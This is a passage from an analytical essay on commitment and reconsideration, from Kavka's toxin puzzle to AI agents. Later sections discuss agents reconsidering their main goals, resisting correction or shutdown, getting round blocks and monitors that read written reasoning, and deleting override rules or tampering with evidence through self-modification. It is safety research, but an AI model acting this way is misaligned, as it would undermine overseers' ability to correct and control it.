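When the writer is tempted to skip the form, completing it would still bring a benefit. A harder test is whether an agent can bind itself by intention alone when it knows it will have no reason to act. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, you will be paid tomorrow morning, before the time to drink. You may then change your mind.

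Intending to drink is hard because you will have no reason to do it when the time comes. By the afternoon you will have the money or you won't, and drinking can only make you ill. If you expect to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. You might promise to give away all your money if you didn't drink, but the contract rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Kavka concludes that people can't intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

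David Gauthier argues that following through can be rational. His essay *Assure and Threaten* (1994) compares following through with never having made the commitment. In the passage that Mintoff (2022) quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, an agent may make and keep a commitment if it expects its life to go better that way than with no commitment. Suppose a day of illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Someone who intends to drink and then drinks ends up $990,000 better off than someone who never formed the intention. Taking the money and not drinking would be worth the full million, but nobody who plans to do that can form the intention. Gauthier's condition doesn't support every commitment. If you threaten a rival and the threat fails, you shouldn't carry it out under Gauthier's condition, because doing so leaves you worse off than if you had never made the threat.

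McClennen reaches the same conclusion about the toxin by treating it as a problem of coordination between your present and future selves. He changes the offer so that the scanner also tests whether you are capable of carrying out your plan. A "resolute chooser" has a general policy of sticking to such plans, and benefits from it because only people with this policy get the million. Bratman had said that habits of non-reconsideration are reasonable if they serve an agent's long-term interests, and McClennen argues that the habit of drinking the toxin meets this standard.

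Bratman agrees that coordination can justify sticking to a plan, but he lets habit decide only the unclear cases, and in the afternoon drinking would clearly do you no good. Drinking also fails the no-regret condition, because you would spend the evening ill, with no more money than if you hadn't drunk, and you wouldn't be glad you did it. Bratman therefore accepts that a reflective agent can't collect the million by intention alone. He allows that McClennen's strategy might still suit a machine.

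Most philosophers agree with Kavka and Bratman that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports this wide agreement and names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) rejects arguments that you can form the intention because drinking would be rational.

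Holton again separates reconsidering from revising. He thinks that once you reconsider, it is rational not to drink. Whether you should reconsider is less clear. You have the money, so the intention no longer has a purpose, but your wish to avoid the illness is what you formed the intention to overcome. If such offers were common, a habit could settle the matter, and Holton suggests that parents would sensibly teach their children never to reconsider these intentions. In the actual world the offer is a one-off, so nobody has such a habit. You also couldn't decide on the spot not to reconsider, because you would already be reconsidering.

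### What should count as news

The writer's rule failed because it responded to any fall in the plan's value. The value can fall because the facts have changed or because she now weighs the same facts differently, and she foresaw the second kind of change when she made the plan. She can separate the two by valuing the plan with her latest estimates of the facts but with the weights she used when she made it:

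*V* = ½ × *latest benefit* − ½ × *latest cost*.

She reconsiders only if *V* falls below zero. The table shows four ways things could turn out by tomorrow morning.

| News by tomorrow | Value with tomorrow's weights | Value with the original weights | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +1 | Do the form |
| The benefit falls to 5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | Drop it |
| The cost rises to 9 | −5 | −0.5 | Drop it |
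| The benefit rises to 14 | +1 | +4 | Do the form |

The old rule fires in the first three cases, but the new one fires only in the second and third, where she should drop the form. She also has to use the original weights when she deliberates. If the benefit falls only slightly, from 8 to 7, the form is still worth +0.5 by the original weights but −2.5 by tomorrow's. A rule that reopened the question at any news and let her decide with tomorrow's weights would let her drop the form over such a small change.

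The original weights aren't always right. Someone who signs up for a marathon at a party may have been in an unusual mood and may judge more clearly the next morning. The new rule protects whatever preferences the agent had when it made the plan, so how well it works depends on how sound those preferences were. This is why Bratman withholds the presumption from policies that arose in a way the agent distrusts.

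The toxin puzzle shows that "ignore foreseen shifts" can mean two things. Under a rule that responds only to unexpected news, you should drink, because by the afternoon nothing has happened that you didn't expect at midnight. Under the formula above, you shouldn't, because it counts only costs and benefits still to come, and the only one left is the illness. Both versions give the same answer about the form, because its cost and benefit are both still to come when the temptation begins.

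They also disagree about ordinary exchanges. Suppose the writer has agreed to review a sponsor's manuscript next week in return for a letter of support this week. Once she has the letter, the review is only extra work for her, so she will back out if she follows the formula. A sponsor who knows this won't write the letter. Holton uses such exchanges to argue that rational people need a tendency not to reconsider their side of a bargain, and need others to recognise that tendency. An agent that only has to protect itself from its own moods can use the formula, but one that others must be able to rely on should also keep commitments whose benefits it has already received, unless something unexpected and important comes up.

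### Telling temptation from news

All this assumes that the agent can tell a shift in its preferences from a change in the facts, which temptation can make difficult. According to Metapsychology's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller tempted children with a sweet they could have immediately when waiting would get them one they liked more. If the two were close in value, tempted children tended to lower their opinion of the better sweet. Holton calls this *judgment shift*. The same shift might lead the writer to believe tomorrow morning that the form's benefit was only 5. The formula would then favor dropping it, and she would think she was responding to new information.

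*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) sketches a reason for her to doubt that belief. She knows that her resolute self disagreed, and disagreement can undermine a judgment, as it may between two people. But the same disagreement could also undermine her earlier self's judgment. She has reason to favor the earlier judgment only if her earlier self predicted the change, because she then knows that she would probably feel this way whether or not the form had become less useful.

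Suppose the form has a 5% chance of really losing its purpose overnight, and that she would notice if it did. Suppose also that in 40% of the cases where it hasn't, temptation supplies her with a convincing argument that it has. The chance that a convincing argument is right is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 12%.

An email from the editor is much better evidence. If the editor would mistakenly call the form useless only 1% of the time, such an email has about an 84% chance of being right. The email and her own thought may seem equally convincing to her, so she should ask how often she would have had the same thought without any change in the facts. She can also ask whether the reason would have changed her mind yesterday. An email about a cut chapter would have, but she already knew that the form was dull.

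Waiting for the temptation to pass is a better check when there is time for it. A smoker who thinks she has found a flaw in her reasons for quitting can examine it next week, and loses little if the flaw is real. The writer can't wait, because waiting would mean putting off the form, which is what she is tempted to do.

Relying on outside evidence has the drawback that there may be none. The person who has resolved to go without water has only her thirst to go by. She could have decided in advance how much thirst she would put up with, and treated anything beyond that as new information. But she would have to judge her thirst while badly wanting to drink, which is likely to make her overestimate it.

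## Letting subgoals yield without reopening the main goal

When an agent drops a subgoal, it has to decide how much else to reconsider. A report writer that gives up on the restricted dataset can look for other data. It can also ask whether the chapter is needed, whether the report is worth writing, and whether it should do what this editor asks. The editor would probably welcome the first two questions, but the designers of an artificial agent usually don't want it to reopen the third.

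Designers want subgoals that are easy to drop and a main goal that stays fixed. Some researchers hope that subgoals are naturally easy to drop, and that designers could build a whole agent out of such goals. Others worry that an agent skilled at dropping subgoals will apply the same skill to its main goal.

### The cake and the restaurant

John Wentworth and David Lorell set out the hopeful argument in January 2025, using the example of a baker who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. The baker has no cocoa powder and has to go out for some. If the oven melts just after the baker gets the cocoa, there will be no cake, and smashing the eggs in the rush to the shop would also be a problem. Getting the cocoa therefore carries an unstated limit that the baker mustn't make the other steps much harder. Baking the cake carries no such limit because the baker wants nothing afterwards, and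 wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done.

In the next version of the example, the baker is a chef whose main goal is a restaurant's long-term success, so a customer's cake is now a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so has reason not to waste ingredients or break tools that many different dishes might need. Other chefs work in the same kitchen, so after using some eggs, the chef should put the rest where the others will expect them, or say where they are.

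Wentworth and Lorell think this looks a lot like *corrigibility*, an AI system's readiness to let people understand, correct and stop it. Their examples show more directly why a chef would avoid damage and keep others informed than why a chef would agree to stop, but the same premise also supports stopping. If the customer cancels the cake, a chef who was baking it only for the restaurant has no reason to finish it or to keep others away from the oven.

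Safety researchers often worry that an agent with almost any goal would have reason to seize resources such as money, because they help with almost everything. In the kitchen, clean plates and empty counters are such resources. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a chef would grab them only if the cake were the main goal. A chef who bakes for the restaurant's sake leaves plates and counters free for the others, and may even clean a counter for someone else to use.

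So far the chef is considerate only towards people who share the same main goal, and might still treat a taxi driver in another city badly. Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the argument to people with other goals. If the same few resources matter for nearly every goal, an agent that keeps them available will stay out of most people's way, whatever their goals. Such an agent might not need a main goal. A mind has to handle subgoals within subgoals anyway, so designers could build one whose goals all work like subgoals, even at the top level.

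Wentworth and Lorell's idea is a research proposal, with no proof or experiment to support it. They suggest splitting optimisation problems into parts and working out what limits each part carries. They also suggest training a system to work with many copies of itself, to see what it learns.

### Limits or a check against the main goal

Max Harms, who also researches corrigibility, agreed with part of this. An agent can pursue money so hard that it ruins whatever it wanted the money for. The process that pursues the main goal must therefore be able to abort and modify its subprocesses, but it shouldn't have to supervise them constantly.

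Harms doubts the rest. The chefs are open with one another because they share a goal, and he expects any two agents who know they share a goal to coordinate, whether or not they are working on subgoals. He also sees nothing new in the point that an agent wouldn't want to build itself a disobedient arm. He asks whether an AI system can stay as obedient as an arm once it is far more powerful than its supervisor. He predicts that an agent with no main goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost anything. He also asks why such an agent, if it had money, would let anyone else spend it.

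The reply was that Harms had pictured separate agents, while the proposal was about goals. Each subgoal is a problem to solve within certain limits, and the hope is that many subgoals and main goals share much the same limits. An agent that respected these limits might still build a lot of batteries, but only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and it would leave the batteries easy for others to use.

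Harms then described two ways to protect a main goal while working on a subgoal. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and is building a factory. It can check each action against its paperclip goal before acting, which Harms calls *forward-checking*. Or it can limit itself to local, reversible changes and build the factory without thinking about paperclips. Such limits save work when the agent pursues several subgoals at once. With five subgoals and ten possible actions for each, there are 100,000 combinations to check against the main goal, but only 50 separate actions to check against fixed limits.

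Harms still expects forward-checking to be more common in simple situations, and he thinks fixed limits usually either fail or leave the agent crippled. He can't see how to turn "keep your actions reversible" into a rule that allows normal work and has no loopholes. He would rather give the agent a rough sense of how reversible its actions should be. He would also have it ask its *principal*, the person or process it answers to, when an action seems outside the normal range. An agent with strict limits and no principal might be unable to do anything.

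Limits don't have to be absolute, and their defenders said they hadn't expected them to be. Another participant suggested internal prices. The agent would charge each subgoal for the iron ore or robot time it used, so a subgoal could interfere with others if it was important enough to justify the charge. Economists can prove that, under certain assumptions, every efficient division of resources has a set of prices that supports it. The assumptions fail when the value of something depends on who else has it, as with a social network. Harms added that some kinds of damage may be harder to price than to avoid, such as damage to the agent's reputation among people who react in complicated ways.

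A main goal can also require an agent to break a limit on interfering with other subgoals. A restaurant may have to close for renovation, which stops every chef from working there for weeks but helps the restaurant in the long run. A chef who never interfered with other subgoals could not decide to close it.

The modest part of the argument still holds despite these objections. An agent that wants the dataset only for the report has reason not to ruin the report while getting it, and to stop when the editor cuts the chapter. The logical theories of relativised goals also imply that it should stop. But an agent can have a reason and fail to act on it, as some of the models did in the simulated investment fund that Arike and colleagues used to measure goal drift.

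The proposal to do without a main goal looks much weaker. From shared limits, an agent can learn what to leave intact, but not when a subgoal has become pointless. It could spend months on an idle computer collecting figures nobody wants without interfering with any other plan. The report writer should stop collecting data because the report no longer needs it, and this reason comes from the level above. An agent with nothing above its top-level goals would need another source of reasons to stop, and Harms's principal is the obvious candidate.

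### Stepping back too far

The main process has to detect when a subprocess is worth aborting. Lucassen (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, calls this ability *stepping back*, which means abandoning an approach that no longer seems promising and returning to the higher-level goal to choose another. Stepping back too rarely or too often wastes effort, as with the bold and cautious agents in Tileworld, so Lucassen concludes that an agent must time this well to complete long tasks.

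Lucassen's examples all come from about thirty seconds of ordinary activity. He drops one proof technique for another, then gives up on the intermediate result he was trying to prove, then leaves his maths problems to get a snack. On the way, he fumbles for the light switch, then feels for it methodically, and finally goes to get his phone for its flashlight. He pictures the agent's goals as a stack, which we can write as a list with the main goal first and the current step last. Stepping back removes the last entry. An agent steps back at every level and in every kind of task, so it gets a lot of varied practice. Lucassen therefore expects the skill to generalise further than most.

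Lucassen argues that an agent should step back exactly when doing so would change what it works on. Parsons and colleagues set nearly the same condition for a robot's intentions, but Lucassen applies it to every entry in the list, including the first.

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the goals its designers intended. Lucassen calls its alignment *unreflective* if it would become misaligned by examining its values and resolving conflicts among them. He thinks most current methods aim for this, and considers it the more promising approach because values that survived any amount of examination would be much harder to build. But suppose an unreflectively aligned agent has the goal "do what the humans tell me". By definition, it would adopt different priorities if it examined its values, so it meets the condition for stepping back. Getting better at learning when to reconsider therefore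 makes it more likely to reconsider the goal its designers wanted fixed.

Lucassen expects the examination to change the agent's values because training leaves it with many conflicting rules of thumb. He compares this to people who would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley but wouldn't push someone off a bridge to stop it. People who try to resolve that conflict often adopt a simple principle that has startling consequences in other cases. A system trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might do the same when it can't be all three. One commenter found the earlier steps convincing but thought this one treated AI systems too much like people. The commenter suggested instead that the goals a system learns in training may carry over badly to unusual cases, which an agent will end up exploring if its attempts keep failing.

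Lucassen himself is quite uncertain. His argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks require stepping back.
2. The skill generalises widely.
3. An agent with the general skill will examine its values.
4. This examination makes an unreflectively aligned agent misaligned.

If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%. People also seem to be a counterexample, since they are good at stepping back in small matters but can pursue a pointless career for years.

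The commenter admitted finishing a neuroscience degree a couple of years after it had stopped being useful, but argued that people usually step back after something fails, and that most life plans are easy enough that they rarely fail outright. An AI system doing difficult research would fail often, so it would often have to question its larger plans. Lucassen accepted the point. He was going to answer that failures in his own research had never made him question whether to do it, but realised that they had.

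### Testing for it

Lucassen's test for stepping back works because evaluators can copy a program. They pause an agent partway through a task, make one copy re-examine its priorities, and let the other continue. If the first copy changes course and the second carries on, the agent has missed an occasion to step back. Evaluators can count these misses and the times an agent stepped back but changed nothing.

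Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in a paper with the same title. They call the mechanism *counterfactual priority change*, because the agent reconsiders when doing so would change its priorities. They describe two risk factors: stepping back by this criterion and having unstable preferences. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for both and found that larger, more capable models tended to show more of each.

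Reflection might remove inconsistencies such as a preference cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences breaks the cycle, but reversing the first makes B the favourite, reversing the second makes C the favourite, and reversing the third makes A the favourite. A designer who knows that an agent will make its preferences consistent therefore doesn't yet know what it will prefer.

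Lucassen and colleagues tested whether models move sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it. They didn't test whether a model that keeps moving up will reject its main goal. The models they tested are also now several generations old.

### Allowing it only where it is safe

Lucassen proposes letting the agent step back where its work depends on it and preventing this where its values are at stake. In one version, developers would train the agent to notice mistakes quickly, on average, when they are only a few levels above the current step, and would leave it slow to notice mistakes further up. An agent stuck because of a high-level mistake would sometimes need a restart.

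The commenter thought this would limit the agent to moderately difficult problems, because an inability to notice past mistakes is "a heck of a disability". The commenter also saw little point in trying to train large-scale thinkers that never examine their values if hard work often makes an agent question its larger plans. Lucassen replied that more attempts would make the strategy harder, but would break it only if the agent kept increasing its effort to get around the block until it either succeeded or became useless for anything else.

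The number of attempts matters a lot if a single success is enough. Suppose a monitor has an independent 99% chance of catching each attempt by the agent to examine its values. The chance that it catches all of them is about 90% after ten attempts but only about 5% after 300.

A goal's distance above the current step also seems a poor measure of the danger in dropping it. Suppose the report writer is correcting a date on a form, ten levels below "write the report". The regional chapter might be eight levels above the form, yet dropping it would endanger nobody. An agent trained to question only the nearest four levels would not notice that the editor had cut the chapter. It would be better to count down from the top of the list of goals and protect only the first entry or two. But this requires an explicit list, and a language model usually has only sentences scattered through its context.

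A block could fail because the agent finds a way around it. Lucassen proposes a test in which a model has to find the prime factors of 20 while a program prevents it from writing any factor that isn't prime. The model would normally divide 20 by 2 and write "10", but the program rejects this. In his imagined example of success, the model notices that something is wrong and writes "ten" instead. A model that can do this might also get around a block on thinking about its values. The test assumes that the important parts of the model's reasoning appear in its written text.

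The block could also damage the agent's other work. Lucassen imagines having his brain rewired overnight by a villain so that he wants above all to build a mound of dirt. After 48 hours of shovelling, he would probably ask himself why he was doing this, and the villain would have to suppress the question again and again to keep him working. Suppressing it might also stop him from noticing that he needed water, and he would then build only a small mound. Lucassen therefore suggests applying the best available blocks to AI systems for long periods and checking whether they get worse at long tasks.

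### An agent that asks what its main goal is

An agent might also question its main goal when nothing has gone wrong. In a thought experiment from 2025, a company releases "SuperClaude", a friendly language-model agent that handles long tasks roughly as well as a smart, focused person and has some long-term memory. It has learned to clarify an unclear subgoal by asking what it is for. When it finishes a task, it usually hands over the result, but it may notice that the user's task was never really its main goal. It took on the task because training made it do what users ask, and several different goals could have produced the same behaviour.

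An agent normally has no reason to change its main goal, since it is unlikely to reach a goal it has given up. But it has reason to understand the goal, because it could fail by misinterpreting it. SuperClaude might conclude in good faith that "follow instructions" was only a rough version of what it really values. While working this out, it might ask how its values would apply if it ran the world, a situation very unlike its training.

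Training on long tasks discourages this to some extent, because an agent that switches goals halfway fails the task. But once the agent stops switching in training, this pressure fades, so its resistance may be only just strong enough for the situations it has met. The same training rewards it for questioning subgoals and interpreting instructions carefully. Memory adds to the risk because the agent could store one unusual conclusion and act on it from then on. In a fictional scenario published by Redwood Research, an agent's growing memories keep pushing it away from its developers' aims, and each correction the developers make works a little less well.

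One reply is that reasoning about a goal doesn't give an agent the power to change it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers have used enormous amounts of computation to train language models to follow instructions, and may have instilled this more deeply than any particular thought has been instilled in people. But hunger strikers still feel hungry and refuse food for a goal they have adopted. An agent could likewise keep its trained tendencies and act against them, at least for a while.

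*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* replies more generally that current models have shown no wish to take over, although their training data includes the idea, so there is little reason to expect them to develop one suddenly. The essay describes Claude 3 Opus as strongly aligned and predicts that models will accept correction if developers ask for this during training. It also asks Anthropic, which makes the model, to check the prediction. The good behaviour of current models is some evidence that their training worked, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that remembers its conclusions and reasons about its goals for much longer.

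Reflection could also help to keep a goal fixed. An agent that realises its goals may change has reason to protect the ones it has now. In a long conversation in which a person kept raising questions about its goals, Claude Opus 4.1 arrived partly by itself at the idea of preventing such changes. This was a single conversation, and the model needed a lot of prompting to go into much depth. But an agent that wanted to fix its goals permanently would have reason to check first that they were the right ones, which could start the examination its designers hoped to avoid.

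### Where reconsideration should stop

A designer has to decide at what level the agent should stop reconsidering, and what will enforce the stop. The table shows what the report writer would lose at each level if it couldn't reconsider there.

| Question the agent might ask | Where it could find the answer | What can go wrong if it never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right form? | The health authority | It fills in the wrong one |
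| Does the report still need the dataset? | The current outline | It finishes a useless application |
| Have I understood what the editor wants? | The editor | It does the wrong job well |
| Should I do what the editor asks? | Its own values, or its designers | It carries out a harmful request |

One reasonable design is for the agent to settle the first two questions by itself and take the others to a person. This is close to Harms's suggestion that an agent should ask its principal when in doubt. It also avoids some of the damage that Lucassen fears from a block, because the agent can still notice that something is wrong with its instructions, though it can't act on its own answer. The designer could let it refuse a request while it waits, since refusing usually does less damage than adopting a new goal.

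This is harder to enforce than to describe. Training may fail in unfamiliar situations, and a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning can miss whatever the agent doesn't write down. Having the agent ask a person works only if the agent recognises that its question is about the main goal. SuperClaude could see its whole inquiry as clarifying a user's request, and so answer the third and fourth questions while believing it was still working on the second. A program outside the agent could block any action that didn't fit the assigned task, but it would need a way to determine which actions fit, and the agent would have to be unable to change the program.

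## Keeping the check intact in an agent that can change itself

An agent that can edit its own program can also edit its override rule. Suppose the report writer keeps its instructions in a file it can edit, including a rule to check the outline after every second step. Each check takes a minute, and the outline is nearly always unchanged. The agent might delete the rule to save time, weaken it to every fiftieth step, or lose it while tidying the file. Without the rule, nothing would prompt the agent to notice the editor's cut, and probably nothing would prompt it to notice that the rule was missing.

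### Why a goal tends to protect itself

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will normally try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to reach a goal if its future versions pursue the same one. The argument also applies to override rules. If looking at the outline improves the report, an agent that wants a good report has a reason to make sure its future versions keep looking at it.

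Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the *policy*, the complete rule for choosing actions, that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that leaves itself alone selects the policy it already has. In a variant, the agent instead selects its next goals, in the form of a function that scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent can make any change at any time. It discounts future scores by a factor *γ*, less than 1, for each step of delay, so a score two steps ahead counts *γ*² times as much as a score now.

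What the agent does with this power depends on how it values the future.

| Type of agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have by then | Either its current policy or its later ones | It adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | Its current policy, whatever it changes | It damages itself by accident |
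| Realistic | Its current goals | The policies it will really have | It resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it set its own score to 1 for every future step by typing a certain command instead of a move. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent predicts that its future self would then have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. Because its current goal is to win, it leaves its goals unchanged.

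The theorem concerns realistic agents. If such an agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will do as well by the original goal as the first would have done. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose the policy now in charge chooses the best available action, judged by the original goal.
2. Suppose this action selects a next policy that would do worse than the first policy after some possible observation.
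3. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so it expects strictly less value from this next policy than from the first one.
4. It could have selected the first policy instead, so its action was not the best available, which contradicts step 1. The next policy must therefore act optimally too, and the same argument applies to the one after it.

The theorem assumes that self-modification earns the agent nothing directly and affects the world only through the agent's later actions. It covers only situations the agent actually reaches. Within these limits, a designer doesn't have to forbid self-modification, so the agent can still make improvements, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

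The theorem protects the agent's performance, as measured by its own goal, but not any particular line of its program. If looking at the outline is worth more than the minute it takes, a perfect agent will keep the rule or replace it with something at least as good. Otherwise it will delete the rule, which will improve the report.

A check that serves somebody else's purpose has no such protection. Suppose a rule makes the agent stop whenever the editor wants to cancel the whole report. The rule helps the editor but not the report, so a realistic agent whose only goal is the report would do better without it. Everitt and colleagues recognise that their realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified goal. If designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may change itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions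 usually lowers the score it expects.

The agent could also leave its goal alone but tamper with the evidence. The chess player might alter the program that reports the results, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Similarly, a report writer that wanted only to see its dataset listed in the outline could keep its rule about checking the outline but edit the outline itself.

### An agent that is only nearly optimal

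No real agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that even a nearly perfect agent can lose a lot of value through bad changes to itself.

They call an agent an *ε-optimiser* if the expected value of its choice is at most *ε* below the best possible. If an agent can't change itself and its policy is always within *ε* of optimal, whatever has happened so far, it never stands to lose more than *ε* from that point on. A self-modifying agent's first policy makes only the first choice, which includes selecting the next policy. Tětek and colleagues assume that this first choice is within *ε* of optimal. The value that the agent can then expect to lose from step *t* onwards, compared with going back to its first policy, is at most

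min( *ε* / *γ*^(*t*−1), 1 / (1 − *γ*) ).

This is the loss as somebody would measure it at step *t*, without discounting it back to the start. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that by step *t* the agent has changed so much that it will lose an average of *δ* from then on.
2. At step 1, anything that happens from step *t* onwards counts only *γ*^(*t*−1) times as much, so the same loss looks like *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ*.
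3. The agent could have avoided the loss by acting the same way until step *t* and then returning to its first policy. Its first choice was therefore at least *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ* below the best possible.
4. But that choice was within *ε* of the best, so *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ* is at most *ε*, and *δ* is at most *ε* / *γ*^(*t*−1).
5. The agent scores at most 1 per step, so it can never lose more than 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − *γ*).

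If *ε* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.9, the most the agent can gain is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Its first choice therefore falls short of optimal by at most 0.01, a thousandth of that maximum.

| Step | Most the agent can expect to lose from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 9.42 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

The bound grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches its maximum at step 67. An agent can perform this badly. Suppose it switches to a new policy at each step and the 67th policy is useless, so it scores 1 at each of the first 66 steps and 0 at every step after that. Measured from step 1, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or just under 0.01, so the agent counts as nearly optimal. Measured from step 67, the loss is 10, the maximum possible. Tětek and colleagues use an agent like this to show that the bound can't be tightened by more than a factor of *γ*.

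Making the first choice more accurate delays the collapse only slightly. Reducing *ε* tenfold, to 0.001, moves the step at which the bound reaches its maximum from 67 to 89. Discounting the future less delays it more. With *γ* = 0.99 and the same *ε* of 0.001, the bound reaches its maximum at step 689.

The bound holds only on average, so an unlucky agent can collapse much sooner. Suppose an alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off after the first step, and the agent's policy is useless by step 2 if it does. The agent loses 9 in that case, or 0.009 on average, which is within the permitted 0.01.

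The same arithmetic applies to an override rule. If the rule will prevent a loss of 5 at step 61, it is worth 5 × 0.9⁶⁰ at step 1, or about 0.009. The agent could delete the rule immediately and still be within 0.01 of optimal. Rules that guard against distant problems are the easiest to lose through this kind of deletion.

The agent that collapses at step 67 makes choices within *ε* of optimal at the start but not later. If every later policy also met that requirement, the loss would by definition never exceed *ε*. Tětek and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly when they interpret it as showing that an agent can drift even if its error is limited at every step. An agent that couldn't change itself could follow the same schedule if it only had to be nearly optimal at the start. Self-modification is a problem because testing the first policy, however thoroughly, shows little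 about the policies that replace it.

### Wrong beliefs do less damage

An agent may instead choose perfectly based on mistaken beliefs. Suppose its estimate of how good each step is can be wrong by up to 0.01. With *γ* = 0.9, these errors add up to at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 over the whole future. In the worst case, the agent overestimates its chosen policy by 0.1 and underestimates the best one by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2.

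Tětek and colleagues show that the agent can lose that much. Suppose one action always scores 1 and another always scores 0.98, but the agent believes that both score 0.99. It may choose the worse action every time and lose 0.02 per step, which adds up to 0.2.

This limit is the same at step 1 and at step 1,000. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that a perfect optimiser with slightly wrong goals selects later policies that are perfect by those same goals, so the error never grows. The loss from mistaken beliefs about how the world works is also limited. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by at most 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65, however long it runs. An agent that discounts the future too heavily also loses no more if it can change itself than if it can't.

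At first, the bound is 0.2 for wrong goals and 0.01 for imperfect choices, but the bound for imperfect choices overtakes the other at step 30. The two errors of 0.01 aren't directly comparable, because one applies to the score of every step and the other to the total value of a single choice. If an agent makes all these kinds of error, its maximum losses add up, and only the part due to imperfect choices grows with time.

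### What the growing loss depends on

Knowing how unreliable it is may not be enough to protect an agent. It could refuse to change itself unless the benefit was clearly larger than its usual error, but it would decide whether to be that careful with the same imperfect judgment. In the example, preventing the collapse at step 67 is worth less than 0.01 at step 1, so an agent that overlooks the danger is still within its permitted error. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that can reason about their own errors more accurately than about everything else, which might be more reluctant to change themselves. A designer could also build in this reluctance, for instance by requiring a person to approve any change to the override rule.

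The result also rests on several assumptions that might not hold in practice.

The bound describes the worst case, which Tětek and colleagues study because a guarantee has to cover it. They don't claim that a typical agent would collapse as quickly as the bound allows, and an agent whose errors were random might do much better.

The loss grows only because the agent discounts later steps. If it gave equal weight to every step of a task of fixed length, the same proof would limit the loss to *ε* throughout. Even with discounting, the agent loses almost nothing by its own standards at step 1. The loss matters to people who care about step 67 as much as step 1 and gave the agent a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Exponential discounting never produces the preference reversals that make temptation a problem, so an agent can lose its override rule without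 ever being tempted.

Unlimited self-modification is the least realistic assumption, since most agents can change only parts of themselves. But Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent in a complicated environment might make almost any change to itself through a long series of small ones.

Finally, nobody outside the agent can correct it. Regular inspections could limit the loss, but only if the agent allowed them. In the example, if somebody inspected the agent every 20 steps and restored its first policy, its expected loss at any step between inspections would stay below about 0.08, as long as the first policy was still within 0.01 of optimal each time.

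### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Everitt and colleagues assume that a realistic agent judges the future by its current goals. Omohundro's argument suggests that any rational agent would. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent can be rational about how it pursues its goals without having to keep them.

Southan and colleagues' argument concerns *means-rationality*, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has, whether or not those goals are worth having. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she didn't fail to do anything her goal required. By the time she declined cake on Tuesday, eating it was no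 longer her goal. They argue that she therefore never failed to take the means to a goal she had.

Some philosophers understand means-rationality in a way that allows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" reading, on which an agent that isn't taking the means to its end can become coherent again by intending the means, dropping the end, or no longer believing that the means are necessary. A common objection is that these don't seem equally rational. Somebody who wants to paint a wall but doesn't want to buy paint shouldn't solve the problem by deciding that painting a wall doesn't require paint.

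The most direct reply to Southan and colleagues is that the agent makes the mistake before losing the goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall will never be blue. She still has the goal when she decides not to press the button, so at that moment she is failing to take a necessary means to it.

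Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say that means-rationality normally forbids an agent to deprive itself of something it will need later, except when that thing is the goal itself. Marian no longer has the goal by the time she fails to finish the wall, so she never fails at a goal she has. Her critic answers that the irrationality lies in not taking the means, whether or not she later fails at something she still wants. This seems right, since a person who wants to catch a train and doesn't set an alarm has already made a mistake when she goes to bed.

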